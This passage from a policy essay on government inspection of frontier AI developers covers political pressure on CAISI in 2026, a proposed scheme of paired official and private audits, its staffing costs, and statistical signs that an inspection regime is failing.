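A government inspector depends on politicians, as several events in the United States in 2026 show. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility toward Anthropic, where he had worked, according to Transformer. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, and Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports of this in a letter to two White House officials. By November the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally, according to two former officials who spoke to Associated Press. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money,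 but critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. The White House might also tell an inspector in that position to go after a company it dislikes.

ARI proposes that government officials conduct every examination at first. Once a regulator certified that enough accredited firms existed for a given type of risk, each developer would undergo two examinations, one by officials and one by a firm it chose. Later, two private firms would do most of this work, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between the results of two examinations would prompt a review. Officials would always conduct some of the examinations, so that they remained able to do the work and to judge how well the firms did it.

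The double examination is the most useful part of this plan because it makes it harder for either the company or the White House to shape the result alone. But it would quickly use up scarce staff. The plan would fit the example budget if private auditors carried out the 12 routine audits, and officials repeated two of them from scratch and did everything else. Officials would then need 2,800 days a year, including the same reserve, which is 14 inspectors instead of 24.

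Government officials should make the complaint visits in any version of the scheme. An insider needs to know that the person hearing the complaint does not work for the company, and only the government can respond to a refusal with a fine or a court order.

### Signs that the mix is failing

A regulator can use up all its planned inspection days without using them well. It should be able to see this in its own records, though most warning signs could also have an innocent explanation.

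| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints never lead to visits | The complaints were minor, or the company fixed the problem at once | Have someone else re-sort a sample of closed complaints |
| Routine audits never find anything | The developers comply | Repeat an audit with a different team |
| Random checks find as much as visits that inspectors chose | Too few checks to tell | Compare several years together |
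| An incident involves a safeguard that an audit just approved | The model changed after the audit | Compare the version audited with the one that failed |
| One developer gets far more visits than the rest | Its models are the most dangerous | Require a written reason for each visit |
| The reserve is gone by spring every year | An unusual run of incidents | See whether it happens three years running |

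If a third of complaints normally deserve a visit, ten in a row would all fail to deserve one by chance less than 2 percent of the time. If an audit has a 30 percent chance of finding something serious, 12 clean audits in a row would happen by chance about 1.4 percent of the time. Either result is a reason to look closer but does not prove neglect, as the arguments over falling deficiency rates at the Big Four accounting firms showed.

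Random checks test the inspectors' judgment as well as the companies. If, over several years, inspectors find no more problems on the visits an AI regulator chooses than on random ones, either the regulator's information is bad or it is choosing visits for reasons other than risk.

Outsiders can look for these signs only if the regulator publishes how many complaints, visits, audits and random checks it handled, how many days each took and what share revealed a problem. Because there are so few developers, it would have to publish only industry-wide totals to avoid exposing anyone who complained.
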